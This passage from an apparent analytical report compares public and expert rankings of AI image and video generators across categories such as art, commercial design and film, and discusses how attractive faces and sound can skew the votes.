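Some models' places differ partly because the two rankings were taken eight days apart. The art ranking has 88 models and the other has 87. The model added in between was probably ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, which was 9th for art but absent from the top 15 in both commercial design and 3D on 21 November. A new model moves every model below it down a place, so without this one Nano Banana 2.1 would have been 12th for art.

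GPT Image 2 had 1,512 points overall at its launch in April but only 1,386 for commercial design in November. The leading OpenAI model in the overall ranking of 3 June, evidently GPT Image 2, had 1,384 points. Most of the fall had therefore happened in the overall ranking by June, and the change of category had little to do with it.

### Measuring the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no tied ranks, the formula is

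ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Ranks for both art and commercial design are available for 44 models. Numbering these from 1 to 44 within each category gives squared differences that add up to 252, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 252) / (44 × 1,935) = 0.98

The same calculation works for other pairs of categories. For the April rankings, it relies on matching all 54 models by developer, licence and number of votes. A few models have near-identical vote counts, and matching them differently could lower the two April figures for text rendering by up to 0.02.

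| Categories | Date | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art and 3D | November | 44 | 0.99 |
| Commercial design and 3D | November | 44 | 0.98 |
| Art and commercial design | November | 44 | 0.98 |
| Photorealistic/cinematic and portraits | April | 54 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic/cinematic and text rendering | April | 54 | 0.96 |
| Portraits and text rendering | April | 54 | 0.93 |

The ranking for text rendering differs most from the others, probably because spelling a slogan correctly has little to do with drawing a convincing face. The commercial design ranking differs from the 3D ranking slightly more than the art ranking does, which fits the same explanation if more commercial design prompts ask for lettering.

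These correlations are high partly because the models vary widely in quality. Voters for art and for design both rank OpenAI's 2026 models near the top and its much older DALL·E 3 near the bottom. That agreement raises the correlation but doesn't help someone choose between two recent models. Among the 13 highest-ranked of the 44 models, the correlation between art and commercial design is 0.94. Among the 20 lowest-ranked for art, it is 0.86.

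The 44 models in the calculation also include few from the middle of the table, where small changes in rating change a model's rank most. The calculation leaves out another 44 models in the art ranking, and 34 of those rank between 16th and 57th. The correlation for the full list could therefore be somewhat lower than 0.98.

### Which moves are larger than the error?

Rating points are a better guide than ranks here. Seventeen models have ratings for both art and commercial design, and a model's two ratings differ by 12 points on average. A 12-point lead corresponds to an expected score of less than 52%, so the choice of category makes little difference for most models.

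Comparing a model's ratings across categories only makes sense if the zero points match. Arena seems to match them by giving one model the same rating in every category. An OpenAI model that appears to be GPT Image 1 has exactly 1115 points in five of Arena's rankings from April to June, overall and by category. If GPT Image 1 is the fixed point, each rating measures a model's lead over it in that category. On average, the 17 ratings are less than one point higher for commercial design than for art, so there is no sign of a general shift between the two.

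The November rankings don't show margins of error. In Arena's May ranking for cartoons, anime and fantasy, the margin was ±19 points for a model with 920 votes, ±13 for one with 2,109, and about ±5 to ±7 for most models with more than 20,000. If a model's rating has a margin of ±13 in each of two categories, the margin on the difference between the two ratings is about ±18 points.

Nano Banana 2.1 scores 44 points higher for commercial design than for art, which would exceed the error in that difference even if both ratings had margins of ±19. It is almost level with MAI-Image-2.5 for art but 59 points ahead for commercial design, where it should win about 58% of votes between the two.

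A few smaller differences are probably real too. Reve 2.1 and Reve 2.0 each have 21 more points for commercial design, while GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst has 21 fewer and Krea 2 Turbo 24 fewer. These differences exceed the 95% margin of error if each model has at least a couple of thousand votes in each category. With 17 models to compare, though, about one difference would exceed that margin by chance alone. The remaining differences are smaller and could easily be due to chance, except possibly the one for MAI-Image-2.5, which has 17 fewer points for commercial design.

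Ranks further down the list have to be compared with those of nearby models. Wan 2.7 Image Pro ranks below GPT Image 1, GPT Image 1 mini, MAI-Image-1, Seedream 3.0 and FLUX.1 Kontext [max] for art, but above all five for commercial design. This difference is probably real, because in June those five models appear to have been spread over about 40 points in the overall ranking, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points.

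Seedream 4.0 (2K) moves almost as far, from 35th to 46th, but the evidence is weaker because scores in the middle of the table are close together. In the overall ranking of 3 June, nine models scored between 1140 and 1155, so an 11-place move could reflect a change of less than 20 points.

### Film stills

Arena has no image category for film alone. The closest is its photorealistic and cinematic category. On 9 April, Arena ranked models in that category, as well as in portraits and text rendering.

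The same model, evidently Google's Nano Banana 2 with web search, led all three categories. It beat the runner-up by 18 points for photorealistic and cinematic images, 33 for text and 3 for portraits, the last of which was well within the margin of error.

Two models just below the leaders ranked in a different order depending on the category. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 scored 41 points above Reve v1.5 for photorealistic and cinematic images, but 35 points below it in Arena's text rendering category, with margins of error of about 13 and 14 points respectively. Gaps of that size mean voters would prefer MAI-Image-2 for about 56% of the photorealistic and cinematic prompts, and Reve for about 55% of the prompts that needed text.

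This is one of the clearest reversals in the public data. Someone making concept images for a film would have reason to choose a different model from someone making title cards, although either model would still win more than 40% of the votes at its weaker task.

### From text or from an image

Video leaderboards usually divide models by what the user supplies. In text-to-video, the model works from a written prompt alone. In image-to-video, it also gets a picture to animate, which lets a film-maker choose how a character or set looks before generating the video.

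On 6 March 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google models first, second and third for text-to-video, and xAI's best model sixth. For image-to-video, it ranked an xAI model first that day, and Google models second, third and fourth.

The ratings don't firmly establish that the leader changes between text-to-video and image-to-video. In text-to-video, xAI's model was 23 points behind the leader and had a rank spread of 1 to 10. In image-to-video, it led the nearest Google model by only 2 points. The two leaderboards also covered different models. For example, the Chinese company Shengshu had a model in seventh place for image-to-video but none in the text-to-video ranking.

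A stronger model can lead in both text-to-video and image-to-video. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch* reported in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had entered Arena with 1,460 points for text-to-video and 1,454 for image-to-video. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 was second in both, with 1,444 points in each. Arena still marked these scores as preliminary, but by 12 May, Arena (2026) listed ByteDance's leading text-to-video model at 1,457 ± 9 and Alibaba's at 1,435 ± 9. Google's best model was at 1,372, 63 points behind Alibaba's.

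### With and without sound

Adding sound to the same model can make a much larger difference. In the image-to-video ranking that Arena (2026) published on 1 December, Google's Veo 3 ranked 23rd with sound and 33rd without. The faster version, Veo 3 Fast, ranked 24th with sound and 34th without.

The gap also appeared in text-to-video. OpenEnvision Lab listed Veo 3 with sound at 1340 points on Arena in February, and CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI benchmarks, listed the silent version at 1257 in March. With a gap of about 83 points, voters would choose the version with sound 62% of the time.

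A video model that doesn't generate sound may produce better visuals than its rank suggests, because voters compare it with models whose clips include voices and effects. This is a problem for film-makers who plan to record dialogue and add music separately.

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem by ranking videos with and without sound separately. In spring 2026, according to *The Batch*, HappyHorse-1.0 led both text-to-video rankings and the image-to-video ranking without sound. Seedance 2.0 led image-to-video with sound by 1,182 points to 1,168.

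Both leads with sound were small. A 14-point gap implies an expected score of 52% for the higher-rated model, and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from the same spring lists both models at 1,211. Their margins of error there were about 10 points, so either model could have ranked first.

Later models show a similar pattern. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance 2.0 at 1,191 points, MiniMax H3 at 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 1,182. Without sound, Gemini Omni Flash was first with 1,368 and MiniMax H3 had 1,356, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*. Gemini led MiniMax by 12 points without sound but trailed it by 2 with sound. The 2-point gap is small, since each rating with sound has a margin of about 9 points.

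Artificial Analysis uses only its private evaluators to rate videos with sound, but its ratings of silent videos also include public votes from before 2026. The two rankings could therefore also differ partly because different people voted. Sound seems to matter a great deal when only one of the two models produces it, and much less when both do.

### What one clip leaves out

Seedance 2.0 produces clips of 4 to 15 seconds. A clip can contain several shots, so voters can reward a model for keeping a character consistent over a few seconds. Their votes don't test whether the same character, room and lighting will reappear in the next clip.

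A five-minute film needs at least 20 clips of 15 seconds, with 19 transitions between them. Suppose one model keeps its characters recognisable at 95% of transitions and another at 99%, independently each time. The first would keep them recognisable throughout the film about 38% of the time, and the second about 83%. Votes on single clips wouldn't show this difference, however many people voted.

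Film-makers can also throw away a bad clip and try again, so a model's best result in ten attempts may matter more to them than its average. A vote usually compares one attempt from each model. It also doesn't show whether a model will follow a correction, such as lowering the camera without changing anything else.

The standard leaderboards also leave out much of what the newest models accept as input. Seedance 2.0 can use up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, and it can extend an existing video or change selected parts. Text-to-video votes test none of these features, and image-to-video votes test only how well a model animates a given picture. Arena has a separate ranking for video editing, but voters there also compare finished clips rather than scenes assembled from them.

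Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video ranking in May, but ByteDance, its developer, lists inconsistency between several subjects, unstable detail and distorted audio among its weaknesses. These could spoil a film made with the model.

### A smaller arena with three categories

Boogu Arena, described in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), offers a separate check. The Boogu Team, which develops an open image model, built it because the team had no access to Arena for its own models. Boogu Arena has three categories: photorealistic and cinematic imagery, text rendering, and stylised art.

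The team wrote about 400 keywords for specific scenes in each category and had an AI model turn them into 1,200 prompts. The ratio of short, medium and long prompts was 3:4:3. The AI model also wrote from the point of view of 27 kinds of user, with beginners, intermediate users and professionals in a ratio of 5:3:2. Every prompt had a Chinese and an English version, and all models received the same one, chosen at random.

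Each model produced one image per prompt. Annotators saw pairs of images without the models' names and could choose either image or call a tie, marking both as good or both as bad. The team collected more than 4,000 votes on nine models, including two of its own, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro finished ahead of Boogu's models in every category, and Boogu's finished ahead of the other open models. But Boogu's "thinking" version, which rewrites the prompt before drawing, gained most over the ordinary version in text rendering. The team attributes this to rewritten prompts that spell out the exact words to draw.

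The two sites' overall rankings were identical for the models that were also on Arena (a rank correlation of 1), and their ratings had a correlation of 0.986. Since the team had no access to Arena, the comparison can cover at most the other seven models. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would match exactly only once in 5,040 tries, so the agreement is good evidence that both sites measure much the same thing overall.

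Boogu Arena is much weaker evidence about categories, because its comparison with Arena uses only overall ratings. It also has few votes per category. Every vote involves two models, so 4,000 votes give each of the nine models about 890, or about 300 per category if they are evenly spread. Even in the best case, 300 votes leave a margin of about ±39 points on a rating. Most of the differences between art and commercial design on Arena are smaller than that, so they probably would not have shown up in Boogu Arena's ratings.

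### General quality or overlapping categories?

The simplest explanation for the high correlations is that a better image model is better at nearly everything. New models tend to improve in every category, as MAI-Image-2.6 did over its predecessor on Arena. Improvements such as following the prompt more closely and drawing objects more convincingly help with both paintings and packaging.

Alternatively, the categories may be too similar to reveal the differences, partly because one vote can count in several of them. Photorealistic images and portraits probably share many votes, which may be why their correlation is 0.99. The same people also vote in every category, and if they tend to choose the more attractive picture whatever its purpose, even categories with no votes in common will produce similar rankings.

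When the same votes count in two categories, they can hide much of the difference between a model's ratings in each. If art and commercial design shared half their votes, ratings based on the remaining votes would differ by roughly twice as much as the published ones. The difference for Nano Banana 2.1 would grow from 44 points to about 88. The average difference among the 17 models would rise from 12 points to about 25, which is enough to reorder many closely ranked models.

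Excluding the votes shared between categories would not overturn the broad order. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads Nano Banana 2.1 by 148 points for art and 102 for commercial design. If half the votes in each category were shared and gave Sunburst a lead of 125 points, the votes that count only in art would give it a lead of about 171 points, and those that count only in commercial design about 79. Sunburst would still win about 61% of those design votes.

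The overlap in votes between categories therefore can't easily explain why the same models lead in all of them, but it may explain why the rankings below the leaders seem to differ so little. Arena could test this by publishing ratings based only on votes that count in a single category.

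## Do experts and professional designers see the same differences?

Experts and public voters mostly agree about which image models are strongest, but tests judged by experts show a larger gap between how well models make attractive pictures and how well they produce working designs. However, each test uses its own prompts, images and questions, so the judges' expertise may not be why its results differ from a public ranking.

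### One model, three tests

The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) compared ByteDance's image model, released that April, with Midjourney v6.1 in three ways.

| Test | Judges | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' leaderboard | The public | The better image for the prompt | Seedream first of the 11 models shown (1158), Midjourney last (1047) |
| Bench-377 | Experts | Alignment with the prompt, structure and aesthetics | Seedream clearly ahead in design, Midjourney slightly ahead in art |
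| Portrait contest | The public | Realism and emotion | Seedream and Midjourney tied for first |

The 111-point gap on the leaderboard implies that voters would prefer Seedream's image 65% of the time. When it opened the leaderboard in 2024, Artificial Analysis asked people to choose the image that best reflected the prompt. That question disadvantages models whose pictures are beautiful but leave out part of the prompt.

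Midjourney seems to have had this problem, since the experts scored it well on aesthetics but poorly on following the prompt and on structure, such as drawing limbs correctly. ByteDance wrote the 377 prompts, which covered five scenarios: cinematic, arts, entertainment, aesthetic design and practical design (such as arranging icons on a slide). The contrast between art and design in the table comes from the aesthetic scores, so the experts preferred Seedream for design even on looks alone.

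The portrait contest used 100 prompts and more than 50,000 votes. Ideogram 3.0 and FLUX1.1 [pro] were 46 and 36 points ahead of Midjourney on the public leaderboard, but finished well behind it in this contest. Voters liked the emotion in Midjourney's faces, although its skin textures were slightly less realistic than Seedream's.

ByteDance also generated Midjourney's portraits several times to avoid overly artistic or abstract results. Suppose 60% of a model's portraits look realistic, and it wins 60% of votes with those and 20% with the rest. If testers always use the first portrait, the model wins 44% of votes, which puts it 42 Elo points behind. If they regenerate unrealistic portraits, with up to three attempts in total, about 94% of its entries are realistic. It then wins 57% of votes and is 52 points ahead.

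ByteDance ran both the expert test and the portrait contest, so it chose the prompts, the competing models and the rules. Not all of these choices favoured its own model, since the repeated attempts helped Midjourney. But the three tests differ in so many ways that they can't show how much of Midjourney's rise from last to joint first came from the subject matter.

### Judging a design without the brief

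Contra's Creative Arena bases its prompts on projects that clients have paid for. Contra removes names and confidential details from a finished project, sorts it into a category with the help of a language model, and writes a prompt for similar work. The seven categories are landing pages, ads, interface components, data visualisations, moodboards, logos and videos.

Each tournament compares four models' outputs for one prompt in six votes. In Contra's example, two models that meet in the first round meet again in the last, so the same pair of outputs changes the ratings twice. Every model has an overall rating and a rating for each category. All ratings start at 1500 and use a K-factor of 32, which is high enough that a small lead in one category means little.

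The judges don't see the models' names or the prompts. They can still notice blurred lettering, clumsy spacing or a misspelled common word, but they can't check whether the output matches the prompt. If a client called Harbor & Rye asks for a logo and a model writes "Harbor & Pie", the logo may still look good to them. They could also miss wrong figures in an elegant chart.

Hiding the prompt could reward a model for ignoring instructions. Suppose a brief asks for a poster with five lines of text. A model that includes only two has more room for a striking picture, and the judges won't know that three are missing. Votes in Creative Arena measure which output looks like the better logo or ad, and only indirectly whether it does what the client wanted. The problem is probably smaller for moodboards, which rarely contain facts or wording that must be correct.

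### When designers can see the prompt

Contra's other project accepts only verified creative professionals as voters and shows them the prompt and any reference images throughout each comparison. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 28 evaluators in 13 countries, who made 5,940 comparisons of ads, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps.

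The evaluators judged three stages of a project. Ideation prompts asked for new directions, mockup prompts developed a chosen direction, and refinement prompts asked for specific changes to a nearly finished design. The table shows the results for still images.

| Work | Model | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | GPT Image 1.5 | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| Ads | Seedream 4.5 | 23% | 23% | 37% |
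| Ads | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 23% | 27% | 13% |
| Ads | FLUX.2 [pro] | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| Brand images | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 38% | 50% | 42% |
| Brand images | GPT Image 1.5 | 33% | 21% | 36% |
| Brand images | Seedream 4.5 | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| Brand images | FLUX.2 [max] | 17% | 13% | 8% |

Hopkins and colleagues label these figures as win rates, but four models' win rates would add up to 200%. These figures add up to about 100% at each stage, so they are probably the share of rankings in which each model came first.

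Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) led at every stage for brand images but came third for ads on average across the three stages. Public votes on Arena in February had put it only 15 points behind GPT Image 1.5, which implies a nearly even split of votes between the two. Arena's commercial design category includes both ads and branding, so its ranking can't show whether voters prefer one model for ads and another for branding.

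The changes between stages are less certain. For ads, five evaluators judged six prompts at each stage, which gives only 30 rankings per stage. In refinement, Seedream 4.5 ranked first 11 times and FLUX.2 [pro] 8 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. According to the paper's text, no model led all three stages in any kind of work, but Gemini 3 Pro Image did so for brand images.

The evidence is stronger for video, where Google's Veo 3.1 took 42% of first places for ideation but 8% for refinement. Its average mark for following the prompt fell from 3.84 out of 5 to 2.78, and evaluators complained that it added new elements when they had asked for a specific edit. Over the same stages, xAI's Grok Imagine rose from 11% of first places to 36%. A film-maker could reasonably use one model to explore ideas and another to correct a shot, but a leaderboard based on single prompts would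 not show that the rankings change between stages.

### How far do designers agree?

If designers disagree, "what designers prefer" depends on which designers voted. Zhu and colleagues, whose dataset TASTE appeared in May 2026, measured this disagreement with two five-person panels. The panels compared outputs from GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 [max] and Seedream 5.0 Lite for work such as presentations, flyers, Instagram posts and logos. Each designer read the prompt first and could still see it while choosing.

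One panel judged the overall design, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged the overall design and whether the colours, layout and text matched the description. The table shows how often two designers put a pair of images in the same order, calculated from the paper's rank correlations. They would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random.

| What the designers judged | Same order |
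|---|---|
| Colour harmony | 55% |
| Craft of the typography | 56% |
| Layout matches the description | 59% |
| Text matches the description | 61% |

Designers agreed more about whether the text was correct than about whether the typography was well made. This fits the idea that people agree more on qualities they can check, although the two panels judged different prompts. Agreement on photo-style images in HPSv2 is about 65%.

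All five designers agreed on 17% of the comparisons. Random choices would produce unanimous agreement about 6% of the time, so the designers shared some preferences. They split four to one on 36% of the comparisons and three to two on the other 47%, where one designer could have changed the panel's choice.

Zhu and colleagues analyse how much designers agree with each other. They don't rank the four models, but others could do so using the votes they released.

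Hopkins and colleagues found that agreement also changes as a project progresses. They measured it with Kendall's W, which is 0 when judges' rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. For ads, it rose from 0.35 in ideation to 0.55 in refinement. Evaluators increasingly judged details such as lettering, which came up in 3% of comments on ideation and about 34% on refinement.

Agreement on landing pages instead fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the refinement stage, all four models produced pages that worked, so the evaluators had to choose by taste. Close ratings can therefore mean that designers find several models good enough, even if each designer has a clear favourite.

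### Small gaps in style, large gaps in design

Designers' individual tastes matter less when judges mark each image against fixed criteria. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) scored 18 models on 1,000 prompts, each in Chinese and English. Its 56 criteria range from anatomy to storyboards. For each criterion that applies, an image gets 0 points if it fails, 60 if it passes and 100 if it excels.

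An automated judge gave the marks. The Alibaba researchers had trained it on more than 130,000 images marked by 80 people with art-school degrees in fields such as photography, directing and fine art. Its ranking of the 18 models correlated at about 0.9 with a separate ranking by senior experts, so it broadly matches their order but may not correctly rank models that are close in quality.

Results for the Chinese prompts show where the models differ most.

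| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Art design | The average model scored above 66, and second to fourth place were about one point apart |
| Cinematic style | The average model scored above 66 |
| Storyboards | GPT Image 2 scored above 84, and the spread between models was among the largest |
| Graphic design | GPT Image 2 scored above 90, more than 30 points ahead of the median model |
| Text accuracy | The models differed more than on any other criterion |

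The choice of model therefore matters more for planning a sequence of shots or laying out a poster than for giving a picture a cinematic look. The storyboard score is based only on single images, so it doesn't measure whether a character would look the same in separately generated shots.

The gaps between models can be larger in one area than in another without changing their order much. Li and colleagues group their criteria into five areas, including aesthetics and "creative generation", which covers design, storytelling and text. The rankings of the 18 models in these two areas have a correlation of 0.98, the same as between art and commercial design on Arena. But the best and worst models are 17 points apart for aesthetics and 31 for creative generation. The same models may therefore lead in both, as public rankings suggest, but the similarity of the rankings doesn't show how much more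 a designer loses by choosing a weak model.

Two versions of Seedream show that a model can improve in function without improving in looks. Seedream 5.0 scored 7.1 points higher than Seedream 4.0 for creative generation but 0.4 points lower for aesthetics. A designer would have had much more reason to upgrade than a user who only wanted attractive pictures.

Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro ranked fifth overall, but it beat the average of the models ranked second to fourth by 11 points on text accuracy and 10 points on storyboards. It may suit storyboard artists better than its overall rank suggests. However, Alibaba also designed the test, and Chinese prompts may favour a Chinese model on text.

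### Models against award-winning designers

All these tests compare models with one another, so even the winner might fall short of professional work. In November, *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with recent winners of two design awards. The researchers reconstructed 403 briefs from the winning works, 100 for posters and 303 for work in 20 categories of the Art Directors Club (ADC) awards. The briefs gave the purpose but usually left the style and layout open. Each model produced one image per brief.

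OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored the generated images and the award-winning works separately, without being told which was which. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover theme, originality, visual organisation, aesthetics and finish, with originality counting for 30% of the total.

| Source | Posters | ADC categories |
|---|---|---|
| Award-winning works | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 79.7 |
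| GPT Image 2 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 78.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Only ArtArk scored higher on average than the award-winning works. Its lead in the ADC categories is negligible, as it scored higher on 148 tasks, lower on 141 and the same on 14. Its lead is clearer for posters, where it scored higher on 57 and lower on 35. The researchers host the benchmark in a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI, so they appear to be connected to the winning model.

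All six models scored lower than the award-winning works for originality on both sets of briefs. On posters, all six scored 6 to 13 points higher for visual organisation. ArtArk leads overall, but it would fall behind the award-winning works if originality made up more than about 43% of the score for posters, or 36% for the ADC categories.

This does not show that ArtArk designs better than prize-winning professionals, because no human designer scored the award-winning works against the models' images. The automated judge may score tidy layouts higher than the experiments that the awards' human juries reward. It was also given only the first picture on each work's award page, which could be a detail of a book or a single frame from a film. In TASTE, nine smaller automated systems agreed with the majority of designers on less than 55% of comparisons, although GPT-6.1 Sol may do better.

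The results by category are more useful for comparing models, because every model is judged against the same award-winning works. The table shows each model's average lead or deficit in the six largest categories.

| Category | Tasks | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | ArtArk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and communication | 59 | −3.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Illustration | 33 | −6.1 | −4.5 | −0.7 |
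| Packaging | 32 | −4.3 | −3.9 | −3.1 |
| Book design | 29 | −5.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Typography and lettering | 28 | −5.9 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Photography | 26 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

Nano Banana Pro is level with Sunburst in photography but about five points behind in typography and book design. This resembles the pattern in public votes, where rankings for text differ most from the others. All six models beat the award-winning works in experiential design, and all except Seedream 5.0 Pro beat them in interactive design, but each of these categories has only four tasks. A still image can't show whether an interactive design works, so the leads in that category are weak evidence of functional quality.

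### Why functional design needs pass-or-fail checks

Some requirements of functional design are either met or failed. *Benchmark prompts*, from IMG.LY, which sells design software, includes a prompt for a honey jar whose label must give the product's name, weight and origin. One wrong character makes the packaging unusable, however attractive the jar looks.

An average accuracy score can make such failures seem trivial. ByteDance measured the accuracy of text in Seedream's images as

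accuracy = 1 − (number of character corrections needed / number of characters requested)

The text on the honey label has 50 characters, including spaces. If one letter is wrong, 98% of the characters are correct, but the manufacturer still can't use the label. A model that gets each character right 99% of the time, independently of the others, produces a perfect label only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

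ByteDance also reported that reviewers considered 94% of Seedream 3.0's images acceptable, based on the text and how well it fitted the picture. It concluded that text was effectively no longer a limiting factor. That may be true for someone choosing one poster from several attempts, but a company that prints 1,000 personalised cards without checking them would have about 60 unacceptable ones.

A preference vote combines these failures with everything else that voters notice. Suppose model A makes prettier labels than model B and wins 65% of votes when voters judge only by looks. Model A spells everything correctly on 70% of its labels, and model B on 95%. If exactly one of the two labels contains a mistake and the voter spots it, the voter chooses the correct label. Otherwise, the voter judges by looks.

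| Mistakes that voters spot | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | +108 |
| Half | 56% | +44 |
| All | 48% | −16 |

A produces six times as many faulty labels as B, but B leads by only 16 points even if voters spot every mistake. Votes don't measure how often each model fails, because voters have to pick a winner even when both labels are right or both are wrong. A buyer who needs correct labels would learn more from the two spelling figures than from the rating.

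Averages of separate marks can hide failures too. Under Li and colleagues' marking scheme, a model could score 60 because every image passes, or because 60% excel and 40% fail. The first model would be safer for routine work, while the second might suit an artist who can discard the failures.

IMG.LY's *Benchmark GenAI image models* reports such checks on 26 models, based on 37 prompts and 2,883 images. Eleven models rendered every required piece of text exactly. Matching a brand's colours was harder. The best model scored 4.11 out of 5, and 16 models scored below 3. IMG.LY's *introducing imgly ai benchmarks* adds that a preference ranking doesn't show whether a model can produce transparent backgrounds. Stickers and other merchandise often need them, but some models draw a checkerboard pattern that only looks like a transparent background.

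IMG.LY has a commercial interest in these findings, because it recommends editable text layers rather than words that are part of the image. But a buyer can check a spelling, a colour value or a transparent background without trusting the company's taste.

Checks are less reliable when they require judgement. The designers in TASTE also marked images for hallucinations, meaning content that wasn't in the prompt or differed from it. They marked about 10% of images as having major hallucinations, but individual designers' rates ranged from 3% to 26%. A check for "no major errors" therefore needs a more precise definition than a check for correct spelling.

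A design can pass every check without being good, as when a logo has the right name and colours but is forgettable. The comments that Hopkins and colleagues collected suggest that professionals first rule out outputs that aren't usable, then favour those that follow the prompt best, and choose between close contenders on visual appeal.

Art has fewer fixed requirements than functional design, so a preference vote comes closer to measuring what matters. Film falls between the two. Viewers' preferences can be a useful measure of a shot's mood, but whether the same character appears in the next shot is a matter of fact. In IMG.LY's tests, the character's appearance drifted between scenes on every model.

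## What besides fitness for the task can raise a rating?

A rating is based on which outputs people chose, not their reasons. A voter may prefer an image because the person in it is beautiful, and a developer may test several versions of a model and publish only the one that scores best. Both can raise a rating without making the model better at the task a user needs it for.

### Attractive faces

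In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people mistake a beautiful face for a well-made image. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and used the responses of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, then rated faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

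The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two of the four faces in each set were real photographs. This let the researchers separate attractiveness from realism. If participants ranked the more attractive of two real photographs higher, the reason couldn't be that the other was fake.

Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". In both groups, people tended to rank whichever of the two real photographs they found more attractive above the other. A pattern this strong would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The effect was larger in the group that ranked by aesthetic preference, so asking about quality seems to reduce the bias but not remove it. Faces that looked trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference.

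The researchers then turned the rankings into a simulated leaderboard with two teams, real photographs and generated faces. In one version, the generated faces were much more attractive, with an average rating of 68 against 34. In the other, the real faces were slightly more attractive, averaging 64 against 54. Both teams started at 1500 with a K-factor of 64, and the researchers ran the comparisons in 10,000 random orders.

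| What participants ranked by | Generated faces' lead when much more attractive | Real faces' lead when slightly more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity or quality | 117 | −3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | 24 |
| Both groups together | 124 | 12 |

A lead of 124 points means people would choose the generated face 67% of the time. The paper gives each rating a standard error of 0.6 points, but this measures only the variation caused by the random order of the comparisons. The 47 participants ranked 940 sets in total. Even if every set supplied one independent comparison, the 95% margin on each lead would be more than 20 points, so only the leads of over 100 points are clearly different from zero.

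Those large leads may be exaggerated. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so a face they had just ranked first may have seemed more attractive. The researchers then used these ratings to pick the teams, so they may have filled the attractive team with faces that had already won.

It is also unclear how large a quality gap the faces' attractiveness had to offset. An AI-image detector rated the generated faces as more likely to be fake in 87 of the 100 sets, but people may not have noticed the difference. A model that draws visible flaws, such as crooked eyes, might gain much less from making its faces beautiful. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

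Arena's vote counts suggest that only about a quarter of its image votes are on portraits. If a model won 67% of those and 50% of the rest, it would win about 54% overall, which puts it 30 points ahead. Few pairs of competing models are likely to differ in attractiveness as much as the two teams did, so the usual effect is probably smaller. Checking votes one at a time, as GenAI-Arena did, might not reveal this effect, because choosing the more attractive of two good portraits looks reasonable.

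### When beauty is what the user wants

A portrait for a perfume advertisement probably needs an attractive face, so a model that supplies one deserves the vote. A film about an exhausted detective may need an ordinary or even unpleasant face. In a wiring diagram, visual appeal doesn't make up for a wrong connection.

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect an image's score only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. That rule is probably too strict for leaderboards, because people leave much of what they want unsaid. A perfume advertiser, for example, may want an attractive image without typing the word "attractive". People who vote on images made from their own prompts can take such unstated wishes into account. Other voters have to guess, and a preference for beauty can influence their guesses.

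The bias toward attractive faces is clearest when the prompt asks for an unattractive one. The researchers generated images for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted them to score higher with a reward model, a program that learns from people's past choices to predict which image they will prefer. With one image model, PixArt-α, the faces' estimated attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the higher-scoring images no longer matched the prompt.

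This matters for leaderboards because developers use people's preferences to train the models that compete there. In August 2026, the researchers looked up all 18 models on Arena's list of open image models. Ten had gone through some form of preference training, three had not, and the researchers couldn't tell from the documentation for the other five. This training could make a model's faces more attractive and win it votes, even if its developer didn't intend to exploit the bias.

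Four of the five preference-trained reward models in the study gave higher scores to more attractive faces, and their scores were more closely linked to attractiveness than to any of the 39 other facial features tested. The exception was ImageReward, which was trained on the choices of people whose instructions stressed fidelity and how well the image matched the text. This fits the finding that the wording of instructions matters.

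Subtracting the estimated effect of attractiveness also helped, cutting the correlation between attractiveness and one reward model's scores from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. But the correction relies on another program's estimates of attractiveness, and that program was trained on data from particular groups of people.

### Other things that sway a vote

Attractiveness can also affect whether people believe an image is real. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues, who showed people only real faces but told them some were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more often people judged it to be real.

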